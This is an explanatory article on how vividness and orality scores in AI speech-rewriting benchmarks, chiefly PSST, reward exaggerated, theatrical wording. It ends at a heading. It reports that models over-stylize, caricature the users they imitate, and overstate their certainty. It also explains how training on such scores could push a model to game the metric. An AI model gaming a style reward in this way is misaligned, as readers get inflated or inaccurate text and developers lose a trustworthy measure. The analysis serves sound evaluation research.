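# How scores for vividness and orality reward exaggeration in AI-generated text, and whether penalties can prevent it

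## What does it mean to grade a text on vividness or orality?

People use language models to rewrite text for particular audiences, for example to turn a research abstract into a talk or a council report into a speech. To find out how well a model does this, researchers grade its output for style as well as accuracy. Two of the qualities they grade are vividness, which means lively, concrete and easily grasped presentation, and orality, which covers the features that make a text sound spoken. A speech needs some of both but can have too much of either, so a grader that gives higher scores for more of a quality may give its highest scores to a text that few people would want to listen to.

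An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a city's transport office has published this sentence, and an official wants to pass the news on to a public meeting:

> The new bus lane has cut the average morning trip from 42 minutes to 36.

Here are three rewrites, also invented:

- Flat: "The new bus lane has reduced the average morning trip from 42 minutes to 36 minutes."
- Well judged: "If you take the bus in the morning, you used to sit there for 42 minutes, on average. With the new lane it's 36. That's six minutes back, enough for a cup of coffee."
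- Theatrical: "Folks, hold on to your hats, because this bus lane, you know, it's a rocket, it's a roaring river of speed, and it has given this city its life back!"

A sensible grader would rank the well-judged version first, because it keeps both figures and turns six minutes into something that people in the room can picture. The flat version is accurate but no easier to listen to than the original. The theatrical version loses both figures, but a grader that adds up stylistic features will rank it first because it has the most of nearly every feature on the checklist, including two metaphors, a filler, a chatty greeting and an exclamation mark.

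### Vividness

The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), placed vivid illustration above mere clearness because it "thrusts itself upon our notice". In his example, the bare statement that an army stormed a town covers everything that happened, but has "all the curtness of a dispatch". A speaker who wants to move the audience describes the flames, the crash of falling roofs and the mother struggling to keep her child. Quintilian also allowed speakers to make an account vivid by adding fictitious incidents, provided that they were of a kind that commonly occurs.

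Research on persuasion mostly uses a definition of vividness by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, quoted in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016). They define vivid information as information that holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, "concrete and imagery-provoking", and close to the audience in space, time or the senses. *PSST* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for rewriting formal text as public speaking, puts emotion under a separate heading and defines vividness more practically, as a speaker presenting information in a lively, easy-to-understand way, for instance by using analogies and metaphors to explain complex ideas.

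The two definitions lead to different judgments of the bus lane described as "a roaring river of speed". The phrase may excite the imagination, but it explains nothing. Nisbett and Ross's definition would let it count as vivid. By the standard of Sun and colleagues, it is both lively and unhelpful, and a single vividness score can't represent both.

More vividness does not reliably make a message more effective, either. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation more than pallid ones, and intentions by 0.39, both small-to-medium effects. Many of those experiments varied pictures rather than wording. Where an experiment had several levels of vividness, the analysis compared only the lowest with the highest, so it could not show whether a level in between worked best. Individual studies also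 conflict. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages as if incidentally, so that people did not have to pay attention, and the vivid ones were less memorable and less persuasive. The colourful language and provocative metaphors seemed to interfere with the message.

Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, even though those messages changed their attitudes no more than less vivid ones did. Someone who grades a text for its impact could easily make the same mistake and overrate the text because it is vivid.

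### Orality

Sun and colleagues define orality as a fit with the norms of spoken communication, with appropriate filler words, simple sentence structures and suitable word choices. In their example, they take a dry sentence about a conference that keeps its calendar under review and add an "uh", a stumble over a verb and a closing "y'know?".

Linguists disagree about how simple speech is. Michael Halliday argued in *Spoken and Written Language* (1989) that writing is "lexically dense, but grammatically simple", whereas speech is "grammatically intricate, but lexically sparse" (quoted in Elbow's *Speech as Product*, 2010). He meant that writing packs many content words into few clauses, while speech strings together many clauses with few content words in each. In one of Halliday's examples, a sentence about stars, the only verb is "is", and the noun "conversion" expresses the action. In Elbow's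 spoken-sounding rewrite, stars convert hydrogen into helium. Elbow, a scholar of writing, admits to trying at least half a dozen versions before finding ones that worked, so making writing sound like natural speech can take deliberate effort.

Miller and Calude (2020), in *The Handbook of English Linguistics*, doubt that Halliday's description holds for speakers in general. His examples sound to them like people with a good command of written English. They find that unplanned talk typically sets clauses next to each other and has few words in each phrase, which is closer to the benchmark's "simple sentence structures". They consider the distinction between planned and unplanned language more important than the one between writing and speech, and they count lectures, sermons and prepared speeches as planned. In a comparison they report of five varieties of English, noun phrases were more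 complex in unscripted speeches than in social letters. Conversation had the simplest noun phrases, and academic prose had more complex ones than the speeches.

In German linguistics, Koch and Oesterreicher's term "conceptual orality" means the degree to which a text is speech-like in its conception, whether it is written or spoken. As Emmrich (2025) explains in *A scale of conceptual orality and literacy*, their model places a phone call with a friend toward the oral end and a speech toward the written end, along with newspaper articles. This is a problem for any score that treats more orality as better public speaking, because each added filler makes the text less like a speech and more like a phone call.

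Ortmann and Dipper (2019) trained a classifier to tell oral from literate German texts, and average sentence length and word length were among its most prominent indicators. Such features are easy to compute but also easy to fake, since a writer can chop up sentences without making them any more natural to say. Emmrich's scale uses a wider set of features, including some that mark the written end, because a count of oral features alone barely separates one formal text from another. Positions on the scale are relative to the 24 texts that define it, so an orality score means little unless one knows which texts those are. If someone added chat messages, Emmrich reasons, they would probably become the new oral extreme and the other texts would move closer together.

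### Two kinds of exaggeration

Exaggeration is wording stronger than the content or the occasion warrants. It can be an excess of style, as in this further invented rewrite:

> "Forty-two minutes, folks! Forty-two long, grey, yawning minutes! And now, you know, pop, like a cork from a bottle: thirty-six!"

Both figures are right, but the tone is far too dramatic for a saving of six minutes on a bus. Exaggeration can also be an overstatement of fact, which needs no theatrical language: "The new bus lane has halved the morning trip." That sentence is as sober as the original, but it is false, because the trip is only one seventh shorter. The theatrical version in the first set of rewrites has both faults, since it also falsely claims that a slightly faster bus gave a city its life back.

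The two faults need different checks. A grader can catch the false "halved" only by comparing the rewrite with the source sentence. To call the popping cork excessive, a grader has to know something about the occasion, because the image might suit a talk to schoolchildren.

Not all exaggeration is a fault. Quintilian called hyperbole "an elegant straining of the truth", which lies "without any intention to deceive", and considered it a virtue when the subject is itself out of the ordinary. But he expected speakers to keep a sense of proportion and consider how much their audience would believe, and he thought those who raised a laugh without meaning to were fools. The ancient critic Longinus likewise warned that a hyperbole pushed too far destroys itself. Quintilian's limit depends on the subject and the audience, so counting metaphors can't show where it is.

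### Who or what does the grading

Most grading of style starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or weights. Three kinds of grader apply such criteria, and the benchmark by Sun and colleagues includes an example of each.

Human raters are the usual standard of comparison. Three graduate students read sets of four texts and ranked each set from strongest to weakest on vividness, orality and two other qualities. For vividness, their guidelines listed figurative language, examples and the step-by-step breakdown of complex information. For orality, they listed informal language, simple structure, filler words and redundancy. The definition has "appropriate" before "filler words", but the guidelines omit it. The students also ranked how strong the style was, not how suitable it was, so a rater could rank the theatrical bus lane text first and still not want to hear it.

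A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Sun and colleagues had Llama 2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, score each quality from 0 (the text lacks the characteristics) to 100 (the text has them). The prompt described orality partly as using fillers and abbreviations more often than an official text does, and the scale had no way to show that a text used too many.

A trained scorer is a model that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples, to output one score. Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five versions of a sentence, each more vivid than the last, and label them 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned a small model, TinyLlama, on nearly 8,000 such examples to predict the label, and built scorers for orality and the other qualities in the same way. The resulting scorer takes little compute to run, but its scores reflect whatever GPT-3.5 labeled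 as vivid. The instructions to GPT-3.5 also mixed vividness with overall quality, since they defined a 5 both as "maximum vividness" and as a sentence so well crafted that nobody could improve it. A model may therefore score higher on vividness or orality by using excessively exaggerated descriptions, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to their system's lack of a "punishment rule".

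### From marks to a score

In absolute scoring, the grader gives each text a number. The numbers are easy to average and to track over time, but they are only comparable if the grader's idea of a 7 stays the same. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem because the grader just picks the better of two texts. The wording of the question then matters a lot, since asking "Which is more vivid?" favours the theatrical bus lane text, while asking "Which would you rather listen to?" probably does not.

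A comparison can also involve more than two texts. For *HoWToBench*, a benchmark of Chinese writing, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked experts to pick the best-written of four texts, one by a human author and three by language models. The two experts on each case agreed 96.7% of the time, and in 137 of 1,302 cases they did not pick the human text.

When a rubric has several criteria, something has to combine them. Feng and colleagues observed that a model judge left to form its own overall mark does this erratically, sometimes averaging the criteria and sometimes stressing one of them, even for the same task. In their method, model judges mark traits of content such as coherence and richness from 1 to 10, and a model sets explicit weights for each writing task, which add up to 1. The score for content is the weighted sum:

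score = w₁ × mark₁ + w₂ × mark₂ + … + wₙ × markₙ

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The table applies two sets of weights to invented marks for three of the bus-lane rewrites.

| Rewrite | Vividness | Orality | Accuracy | Total, weights 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | Total, weights 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well judged | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Theatrical | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
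| Popping cork | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When style carries most of the weight, the theatrical version scores higher than the well-judged one. Giving accuracy more weight reverses that order, but the popping cork is accurate, so it still ranks first under any set of positive weights. Lowering its rank would require a criterion that penalizes excess, or a negative weight. Feng and colleagues allow weights between −1 and 1, but a negative weight on vividness would also lower the score of the cup of coffee.

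### What the scores are for

The most familiar use of these grades is to rank models. Feng and colleagues compared ten models, and their ranking had a correlation of up to 0.93 with a ranking by human annotators, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A bias toward theatrical wording does limited harm here, because it puts some models in the wrong order and misleads people choosing between them but doesn't change how the models write.

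Developers can also use a score to select among drafts. For example, the model writes sixteen versions of a speech, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the grader rewards exaggeration, the audience hears the most exaggerated version, even when most of the others were sound.

The score has the most influence when it is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces a text, the text receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make texts with high rewards more likely. Over many repetitions, the model's ordinary writing shifts toward writing that earns high rewards. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. It applies especially strongly here because training can push the model toward wording that was rare or absent in the texts first used to check the score.

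## What did a benchmark for public-speaking style find?

Sun and colleagues asked language models to turn formal texts into speeches, then measured how strongly each speech showed the style of public speaking and how much of the original information it kept. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which newer models have long since replaced, so the results describe how models wrote in 2024. The scoring method is of more lasting interest because it lacks what its designers called a "punishment rule".

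### The task and the texts

The benchmark is called PSST, short for public-speaking style transfer. Earlier work on style transfer mostly changed single sentences in one simple way, such as from formal to informal. Sun and colleagues wanted to change the style of whole passages, and chose information-dense source texts: Reuters news reports, Wikipedia articles and abstracts of research papers. They grouped the texts by length, with 120 each at about 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

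The benchmark compares models' speeches with real TED talks (short talks for a general audience), political speeches, academic presentations and lectures. None of these human talks was a spoken version of a source text. One illustration compares a TED talk about drawing electronic circuits with a model's speech about commutative algebra, but a human mathematician might well have sounded different from the engineer too. The benchmark can therefore show that models' speeches score higher on average than human talks, but not how a good speaker would have presented the same text.

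To decide what to measure, the researchers took seven candidate features from the literature on public speaking: interactivity, emotionality, vividness, filler words, ambiguity, abbreviations and informal vocabulary. Three annotators read 300 sentences from the human talks. For each sentence, they marked every feature it contained and picked the one that did most to make it sound like public speaking. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

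Interactivity, emotionality, filler words and vividness stood out. Sun and colleagues merged filler words with ambiguity, abbreviations and informal vocabulary into a single feature, orality, because these often occurred together. The four resulting sub-styles were vividness, orality, interactivity (engaging the audience with questions or imagined situations) and emotionality (expressing views and feelings appropriate to the events). The annotations showed which features human speakers use, but not how much of each a speech should have, because annotators ticked a feature whether a sentence had a little of it or a lot.

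### How the scorer works

Each scorer is a TinyLlama model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote and labeled from 1 to 5. A single prompt covered both the writing and the labeling, to keep the labels consistent with the sentences. The prompt for orality suggested contractions, shorter sentences, rephrasing and fillers such as "you know". The vividness prompt allowed 10 to 20 extra words, but the orality prompt set no limit on length, so the most oral examples could be much longer than the least oral ones.

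A scorer trained on sentences needs some way to grade a whole speech. Sun and colleagues split the speech into sentences and slide windows of one, two, three and four sentences along it. With three-sentence windows, the scorer grades sentences 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, then 3 to 5, and so on to the end. They average the grades for each window size, and then average the four averages:

style score = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) / 4

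Here mₙ is the mean grade of all windows of n sentences. A speech of ten sentences, for example, has ten windows of one sentence, nine of two, eight of three and seven of four. If the mean grades for these four lengths are 2.0, 2.4, 2.7 and 2.9, the score is their average, 2.5. For reporting, the researchers multiply scores by 20, so the scale of 1 to 5 becomes 20 to 100 and 2.5 becomes 50. The calculation only averages grades and subtracts nothing for a sentence that has too much style.

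An average also does not show where in a speech the style appears, so Sun and colleagues divide each sequence of window grades into five consecutive segments and report the mean of each.

### Agreement with human rankings

The researchers checked the scorer against the three graduate students' rankings of 100 sets of four speeches. The students agreed well with one another (an alpha of 0.82). The table shows how closely the scorer and Llama 2-Chat-70B, the much larger model judge, matched the students' rankings. The figures are rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no correlation.

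| Sub-style | Trained scorer (TinyLlama) | Model judge (Llama 2-Chat-70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 84.50 | 51.11 |
| Interactivity | 81.54 | 50.05 |
| Emotionality | 76.29 | 56.98 |
| Orality | 72.94 | 13.98 |

The model judge's ranking of orality barely matched the students' ranking. The judge also gave the same text different scores on different runs, and sometimes gave equal scores to speeches that plainly differed in strength. Sun and colleagues suspect that the scorer did better because it graded a few sentences at a time. That may be right, but the scorer also had special training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

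The students ranked the texts by strength of style rather than quality, so the correlation of 84.50 shows only that the scorer can tell more style from less. Models wrote all of those texts, but the main results depend on comparing models' speeches with human talks. Nobody checked whether the scorer ranks the two against each other as people would.

### Testing what information survives

Sun and colleagues measured semantic preservation with a reading test. GPT-4 wrote 20 multiple-choice questions about each source text, ten on stated facts and ten on matters such as cause and effect, the speaker's emotions and the intended audience. Each question had four options, including "Unanswerable". Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the questions from the source text and then from the speech. Lower accuracy on the speech suggests that it lost or blurred some of the source's content.

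In one example, a Reuters report said that the first round of trade talks had ended on Sunday. GPT-3.5's speech left out the day, and the answering model chose "Unanswerable". In another, the speech introduced an error that would have misled a listener. A Wikipedia article explained that transfer RNA molecules read the genetic message three letters at a time, but Llama-3-70B's speech attributed this to the ribosome, and the answering model did the same.

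The reading test agreed with human rankings of how well speeches preserved information better than two standard measures of text similarity did. Its correlation was 75.00, compared with 66.67 for BERTScore and 60.00 for BLEURT, though the comparison covered only 20 sets of three speeches. The researchers also tested it more directly by checking 100 questions that the answering model got right from the source and wrong from the speech. In 87 cases, the speech lacked the information. When GPT-4 wrote questions from the speeches themselves, the answering model got 98% right, so the spoken style alone was not causing its errors.

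### Model speeches against human talks

Each model worked from two kinds of prompt. The concise prompts simply asked for a speech, for example one that "would captivate an audience". The enhanced prompts asked for vividness, interaction, feeling and natural spoken language, but also told the model to preserve the content and not to overdo the style. These are the results for texts of about 800 tokens:

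| Text | Vividness | Orality | Interactivity | Emotionality | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 42.67 | 51.50 | 41.11 | 42.36 | – |
| Political speeches | 54.91 | 45.92 | 47.56 | 53.57 | – |
| Course teaching | 33.77 | 33.60 | 29.72 | 29.70 | – |
| Source texts | 28.79 | 21.07 | 23.54 | 26.20 | 95.66 |
| Plain paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 34.92 | 20.88 | 27.22 | 31.42 | 88.17 |
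| GPT-3.5, concise prompt | 71.39 | 79.66 | 69.24 | 68.79 | 65.50 |
| GPT-3.5, enhanced prompt | 66.89 | 79.58 | 64.27 | 65.46 | 71.83 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise prompt | 48.08 | 63.38 | 47.98 | 48.29 | 77.50 |
| Llama-3-70B, enhanced prompt | 42.69 | 60.68 | 43.80 | 42.58 | 82.50 |

TED talks scored about 14 points higher on vividness than the source texts, while GPT-3.5's speeches with the concise prompt scored about 43 points higher. In one example, an enhanced prompt told GPT-3.5 to "avoid over embellishment" in a speech based on an abstract about triangulated categories, a topic in advanced algebra. The speech compared the mathematics to a treasure chest, a symphony, a jungle and a game of pass-the-parcel, none of which explains what a triangulated category is. It ended by inviting the audience on "a mathematical adventure filled with twists, turns, and revelations".

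How far the other models overdid vividness depends on which kind of human speech they are compared with. With the concise prompts, the five Llama models scored between 47.93 and 52.57 on vividness, above the TED talks but below the political speeches. The finding on orality is firmer, because every model scored higher than all three kinds of human speech with every prompt.

The orality scale is doubtful. Teachers speak their lessons aloud, yet course teaching scores only 33.60 on orality, closer to the written source texts than to the TED talks. Perhaps the transcribers left out the fillers, or perhaps the scorer detects only the chatty kind of speech that GPT-3.5 wrote for its training. The vividness scale is doubtful too. At 1,200 tokens, GPT-3.5's plain paraphrases, written without any instruction to be vivid, scored 40.17 on vividness, almost as high as TED talks of that length (41.45).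 Because the scorer learned vividness from GPT-3.5's sentences, it may overrate that model's habits and so inflate the gap between the model and the human speakers, though the triangulated categories suggest that inflation doesn't explain the whole gap.

#### Lost information

The model in the reading test got about a third of the questions wrong when it answered from GPT-3.5's speeches. Even a plain paraphrase lowered accuracy from 95.66% to 88.17%, so the style doesn't account for all of that loss. Llama-3-70B with the enhanced prompt did better, and its speeches at 400 and 1,200 tokens preserved as much information as the paraphrases, or slightly more.

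Sun and colleagues observe that models with stronger styles tend to obscure more key information. This is plausible, because metaphors take up space that could have gone to facts. But their own results include a clear exception. Llama-2-13B, with the concise prompt, scored far lower on vividness than GPT-3.5 (52.57 against 71.39) and still lost slightly more information. A mild style doesn't guarantee a faithful speech, so an evaluation has to check style and faithfulness separately.

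#### The warning against excess

The enhanced prompts lowered the vividness scores of all six models by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Llama-3-70B ended up within 0.02 points of the TED average, but GPT-3.5 still scored 24 points above TED talks despite the warning.

Orality instead rose in all three Llama 2 models, from 63.90 to 64.39 in the 7B version (7 billion parameters), from 65.45 to 72.37 in the 13B version and from 63.11 to 68.20 in the 70B version. The wording of the prompts is a likely explanation. One included an instruction to use "filler words and informal expressions sparingly", which may have led the models to add fillers they might otherwise have left out. The concise prompts didn't mention fillers. Telling a model to use a feature sparingly may mainly encourage it to use that feature, at least with models of that generation.

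#### Openings and endings

In TED talks, the style is spread fairly evenly, with slight rises at the beginning and end, where speakers greet the audience and say goodbye. In the models' speeches, it rose much more at both ends, particularly in interactivity and orality. Llama-3-70B's speech on commutative algebra, for instance, opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and closes by announcing "a whole new world of possibilities". Sun and colleagues suggest that models may pay most attention to the beginning and end of a long text, or may be "lazy" in the middle, but their experiments don't test either explanation.

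The overall score is an average, so a speech with a theatrical opening and a dull middle can get the same score as one with a moderate style throughout, even though an audience would easily tell them apart.

### The missing "punishment rule"

The phrase comes from the paper's list of limitations, where Sun and colleagues concede that exaggerated descriptions may raise a score. They propose no formula for the rule and do not say when a strong style becomes excessive.

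Exaggeration, or over-stylization, is one of the benchmark's main findings. The researchers detected it by comparing the models' scores with those of TED talks and treating closeness to the human scores as the sign of a good model. But the vividness score doesn't include this comparison, so a program that sorts speeches by vividness will rank 71.39 above 42.67, even though a reader of the whole table can see that 71.39 is too high. Distance from the TED average could serve as a penalty, but Sun and colleagues did not use it as one.

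They do mention a related danger in their ethics statement. They warn that turning a text into a speech makes a model more likely to write in an "inflammatory" way, although they saw no violent or discriminatory language in their results.

### Do newer models still over-stylize?

Nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on newer models, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of writing. That evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns models from 2024 and 2025 or small versions of later ones.

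#### Imitating people

The clearest cases of excess come from experiments in which a model imitates a particular person. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models write replies as 1,186 real users of X, and compared them with the users' actual replies to the same posts during the 2024 US presidential election. Each model received only the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's profile and 30 of their posts in the other.

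The real posts helped the models match the users' politics and vocabulary, but also led to caricature. About 13% of the human posts contained emojis and 4% hashtags, while over 49% of the Mistral models' replies contained them. In replies by a DeepSeek model, the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as frequent as in the human posts, and some partisan hashtags were 10 to 15 times as frequent. Most models also wrote replies more toxic than the typical post they had seen from that user. So these models exaggerated the users' style even though they had examples of it. Nudo and colleagues think training makes models favour a group's most salient markers, but they did not test this.

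CoMPosT, a 2023 test of caricature, uses two scores, as *Shachi* (2025) describes it. One measures whether a simulated person differs from the model's default voice, and the other measures how far the model amplifies the features associated with that person and topic. A style-strength score lacks the second measure, so it cannot separate a recognisable style from an overdone one.

Similar distortions appear in the opinions models express. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built simulated people from the answers of respondents to an American election survey. They measured polarization as the difference between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one, on a scale of warmth from 0 to 100. With full descriptions, the simulated people showed a gap 15 points wider than the real respondents did. When the sentences about whom the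 person loves or hates were deleted, the gap fell to the survey's level, and when party membership was deleted too, it fell below that level. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, behaved similarly.

The experiment by Michailidis and colleagues measured attitudes, not wording, but their proposed explanation may also apply to style. They suggest that a model treats every trait in a description as an instruction to display it, even if the trait matters little to the person. The Llama 2 models' response to the mention of fillers would fit that pattern. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found that models' simulated people became harder to tell apart as their descriptions became richer.

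#### Rhetorical figures and strong claims

In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), two annotators looked for similes, metaphors, antithesis and hyperbole in texts by people and by six models. Of the models, GPT-4.1 used these devices most, with similes in all 100 of its texts. A Qwen model used them more selectively and was rated higher for originality, so not all models use them as heavily as GPT-4.1.

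*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes a figure of speech in which the writer denies a modest claim and replaces it with a grander one, as in "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." The paper presents this as a signature of machine writing. It also cites a large comparison of human and model texts, in which models trained to follow instructions differed more from human style than models without that training, and larger models did not close the gap.

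Models' persuasive writing also tends toward emphasis. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found that texts in which models intensify persuasion contain more comparative and superlative adverbs than human texts do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models advised quiz-takers on their answers. The people used hedging words about 40% more often, and the models used many more maximizers, words like "completely" and "absolutely". A vividness score would probably miss this sort of exaggeration, which overstates certainty without colourful language.

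#### Editing other people's writing

Models can also make a text's language more emotional when nobody has asked for more style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with experts' feedback and the students' own revisions, all from before the release of ChatGPT. Three models, including GPT-5 mini, revised the same first drafts, and the researchers compared the revisions using a dictionary of words with emotional associations. The models' general revisions raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54% and of negative words by 24 to 38%. The students' revisions typically changed any category by less than 5%. The rough doubling reported in the paper's introduction is more than these figures support.

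A dictionary count does not account for context, so a sober sentence about a fatal accident can register as emotional. The rise in emotional language is still hard to dismiss, because the models and the students started from the same drafts. But the revisions did not make the essays more like speech. They increased adjectives by 57 to 90% and cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, which Abdulhai and colleagues interpret as a shift from personal experience toward formal, impersonal prose.

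The direction of such changes depends partly on the text. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), models made physicians' conversational replies more supportive in tone but moderated the emotional extremes in institutional medical texts. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models made personal stories more distant and abstract, and therefore less vivid by most definitions, whether the prompt said "improve" or "rewrite".

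#### Sounding spoken

There is less evidence on orality, and it is more favourable to the models. *DuplexGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating dialogues between people and AI assistants, used a model to rewrite written conversations as spoken ones and compared the results with Switchboard, a collection of real telephone conversations. The user's lines had a human-like rate of fillers but fewer repetitions than natural speech. A rate of fillers that suits a telephone call could still be too high for a public speech. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), three models generally used the dialect's grammatical features less than human writers did. The paper also warns of melodrama, but attributes it to the models' positive tone rather than to an excess of dialect.

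*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared 16 models with human writers across many genres. Each model read the first 500 words of a text and was asked to continue it in the same style, and the researchers compared the result with the real continuation. One of their scales runs from "involved" writing, which is informal and interactive, to "informational" writing. Most models moved toward the informational end, away from the features that an orality score rewards. Newer and larger models were not necessarily closer to the human texts, and the best overall match in English was a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions.

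Milička and colleagues print an example from a memoir about hope. The human author continues in plain words about longing and promises, and Llama's version is similar. GPT-4.5 writes of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving", which the researchers call a marked exaggeration of the style, although the prompt asked only for more of the same. This is a single passage, but a model can evidently make the adjectives in a text more extravagant without making it sound any more like speech.

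## Why can a style score give its highest marks to exaggeration?

A score for style strength goes up whenever a text shows more of the style, even if readers like the text less. Adding a comparison or a conversational phrase to a dry text improves it at first, but after some point adding more usually makes it worse for readers while the score keeps rising.

### A rising score and a peaked approval

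An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose that texts come in five strengths of vividness, from 1 (flat) to 5 (theatrical), and that the score is simply the strength, x. Readers' approval, Q, is highest at strength 3 and falls away on both sides:

Q = 5 − (x − 3)²

| | Flat | | Well judged | | Theatrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, which is also the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Readers' approval | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

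Among the bus-lane rewrites, the bare statement of the two figures might score 1, the cup of coffee version 3 and the roaring river version 5. The flat version gets the lowest score and the theatrical one the highest, although readers dislike them equally.

Suppose a researcher checks the score against readers' opinions before using it, but has only mild texts, of strengths 1 to 3. The correlation between score and approval is then about 0.96, and their rank correlation, which uses only the order of the texts, is 1. With the same scoring rule, the correlation is zero over all five strengths, because the fall in approval above strength 3 cancels the rise below it. Over strengths 3 to 5 it is about −0.96, so the result depends on which texts the researcher tests.

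The researcher might also fit a straight line to the mild texts. The best line is roughly Q = 2x − 0.7, which predicts an approval of 9.3 for a text of strength 5, but the true approval is 1.

The public-speaking benchmark has a similar gap between the texts people would normally check and the texts a model can write. In Sun and colleagues' results, over two thirds of the vividness scale lies above the average TED talk, and GPT-3.5's speeches score well into that region. Someone who looked only at the source texts, plain paraphrases and TED talks might conclude that more vividness is better, since average vividness rises in that order. The comparison is loose, because a talk's average includes many plain sentences and nobody asked readers how much they liked any of these texts.

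The curve is symmetrical only for convenience. The argument requires only that readers' approval start to fall somewhere within the range of strengths a model can write, and that point depends on the audience and the occasion. If approval peaked at strength 5, as it might for a pantomime, it would rise with the score across the whole range.

### Anchors that mix amount with quality

Many rubrics define each mark on a scale with a description called an anchor. An anchor can describe how much of a trait a text has or how good the text is. If it describes both, the grader has to assume that the text with the most of that trait is also the best.

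Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 prompts with anchors of this kind. The vividness prompt defined a 5 as both maximum vividness and a sentence that nobody could improve. The orality prompt described a 4 as "highly suitable for spoken communication" and a 5 as both maximal and impossible to improve.

If approval peaks at strength 3, the best-crafted sentence is a 3 and the most vivid one is a 5, so no sentence can fit both halves of such an anchor. Because the prompt required each sentence to be stronger than the last, a higher score meant more vividness rather than better writing. But anyone who reads the anchors could still take a 5 to mean an excellent sentence.

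The vividness prompt can be defended because its full wording is that nobody could improve the sentence "in terms of vividness", which might refer only to the amount of vividness. This defence doesn't work for orality, because suitability for spoken communication depends on how well a sentence fits the situation. A sentence with a hesitation at every other word sounds very much like speech but would be unsuitable in almost any conversation or talk.

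A scale of emotional intensity shows how to avoid the confusion. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) studied what happens to a message when language models relay it 100 times in a row, and used a model judge to rate the emotional tone of texts from 1 to 7. The middle of the scale stands for clear emotions with "balanced delivery". The top stands for "overwhelming emotion, hyperbolic, all-caps, exclamations", so readers are unlikely to mistake a 7 for praise.

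Ghafouri and Ferrara tested the judge on five versions of a social media post about a new job, ranging from a bare announcement to one that begins "I'M SHAKING". The judge rated each version 20 times. When it rated one post at a time, the average rating rose with each level of intensity, from 1.80 to 5.95. When it rated all five together, the average rose from 1.95 to 6.95. Ratings of the most intense post varied widely when the judge rated it alone, with a standard deviation of 2.11, so clear anchors don't guarantee steady ratings.

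The scale measures only how much emotion a text contains, so Ghafouri and Ferrara could report that emotion faded as models relayed a message, and they didn't have to call the change an improvement or a decline. They ran separate experiments to learn how the relayed texts came across to people. A vividness scorer could likewise give one number for how vivid a text is and another for whether readers want it that vivid.

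### Criteria that count devices

Counting seems to make the grading of style objective. People may disagree about whether an essay is well written, but they should be able to agree on whether it contains two metaphors.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed a rubric that three university students of Korean language and literature had applied to 30 argumentative essays. One of its 16 criteria, creative wording or style, gives ten points for at least two instances, five for one and zero for none. An essay with twenty strained images therefore earns the same ten points as an essay with two apt ones. A writer who has used no images gains five points for adding one, even if the argument is clearer without it.

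Only two images can earn points, so there is no incentive to add a third. If each image earned five points without a limit, the essay with twenty images would get 100 points from this criterion alone, and the best strategy would be to add as many as possible. Even with the limit, an essay with too many images loses no points under this criterion.

Other criteria in the same rubric can detect excess. One gives five points if the register suits the genre and none if it does not. It explicitly covers colloquial expressions, so an essay can lose points for being too chatty. Another gives five points if the amount of repetition is appropriate. Both depend on whether the writing fits its purpose, which a count can't establish.

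Counting creative expressions did not produce much agreement in this study either. The reliability of the three readers' average mark for creative wording was only 0.361, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the margin of error included zero. Readers still have to decide which expressions are creative.

The study reveals a weakness in the rule, but no essay seems to have exploited it. The essays by language models averaged 0.64 points out of ten for creative wording, and those by school students averaged 1.39. The readers wrote the rubric after the essays existed, so the models could not have exaggerated to satisfy it.

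In their vividness prompt, Sun and colleagues come close to an explicit count of vivid elements. They ask for sentences "progressively increasing in vivid elements" and suggest analogies, metaphors and examples as ways to achieve this. A scorer trained on the results is likely to rate a sentence with three images above a sentence with one.

### Averages that hide a failure

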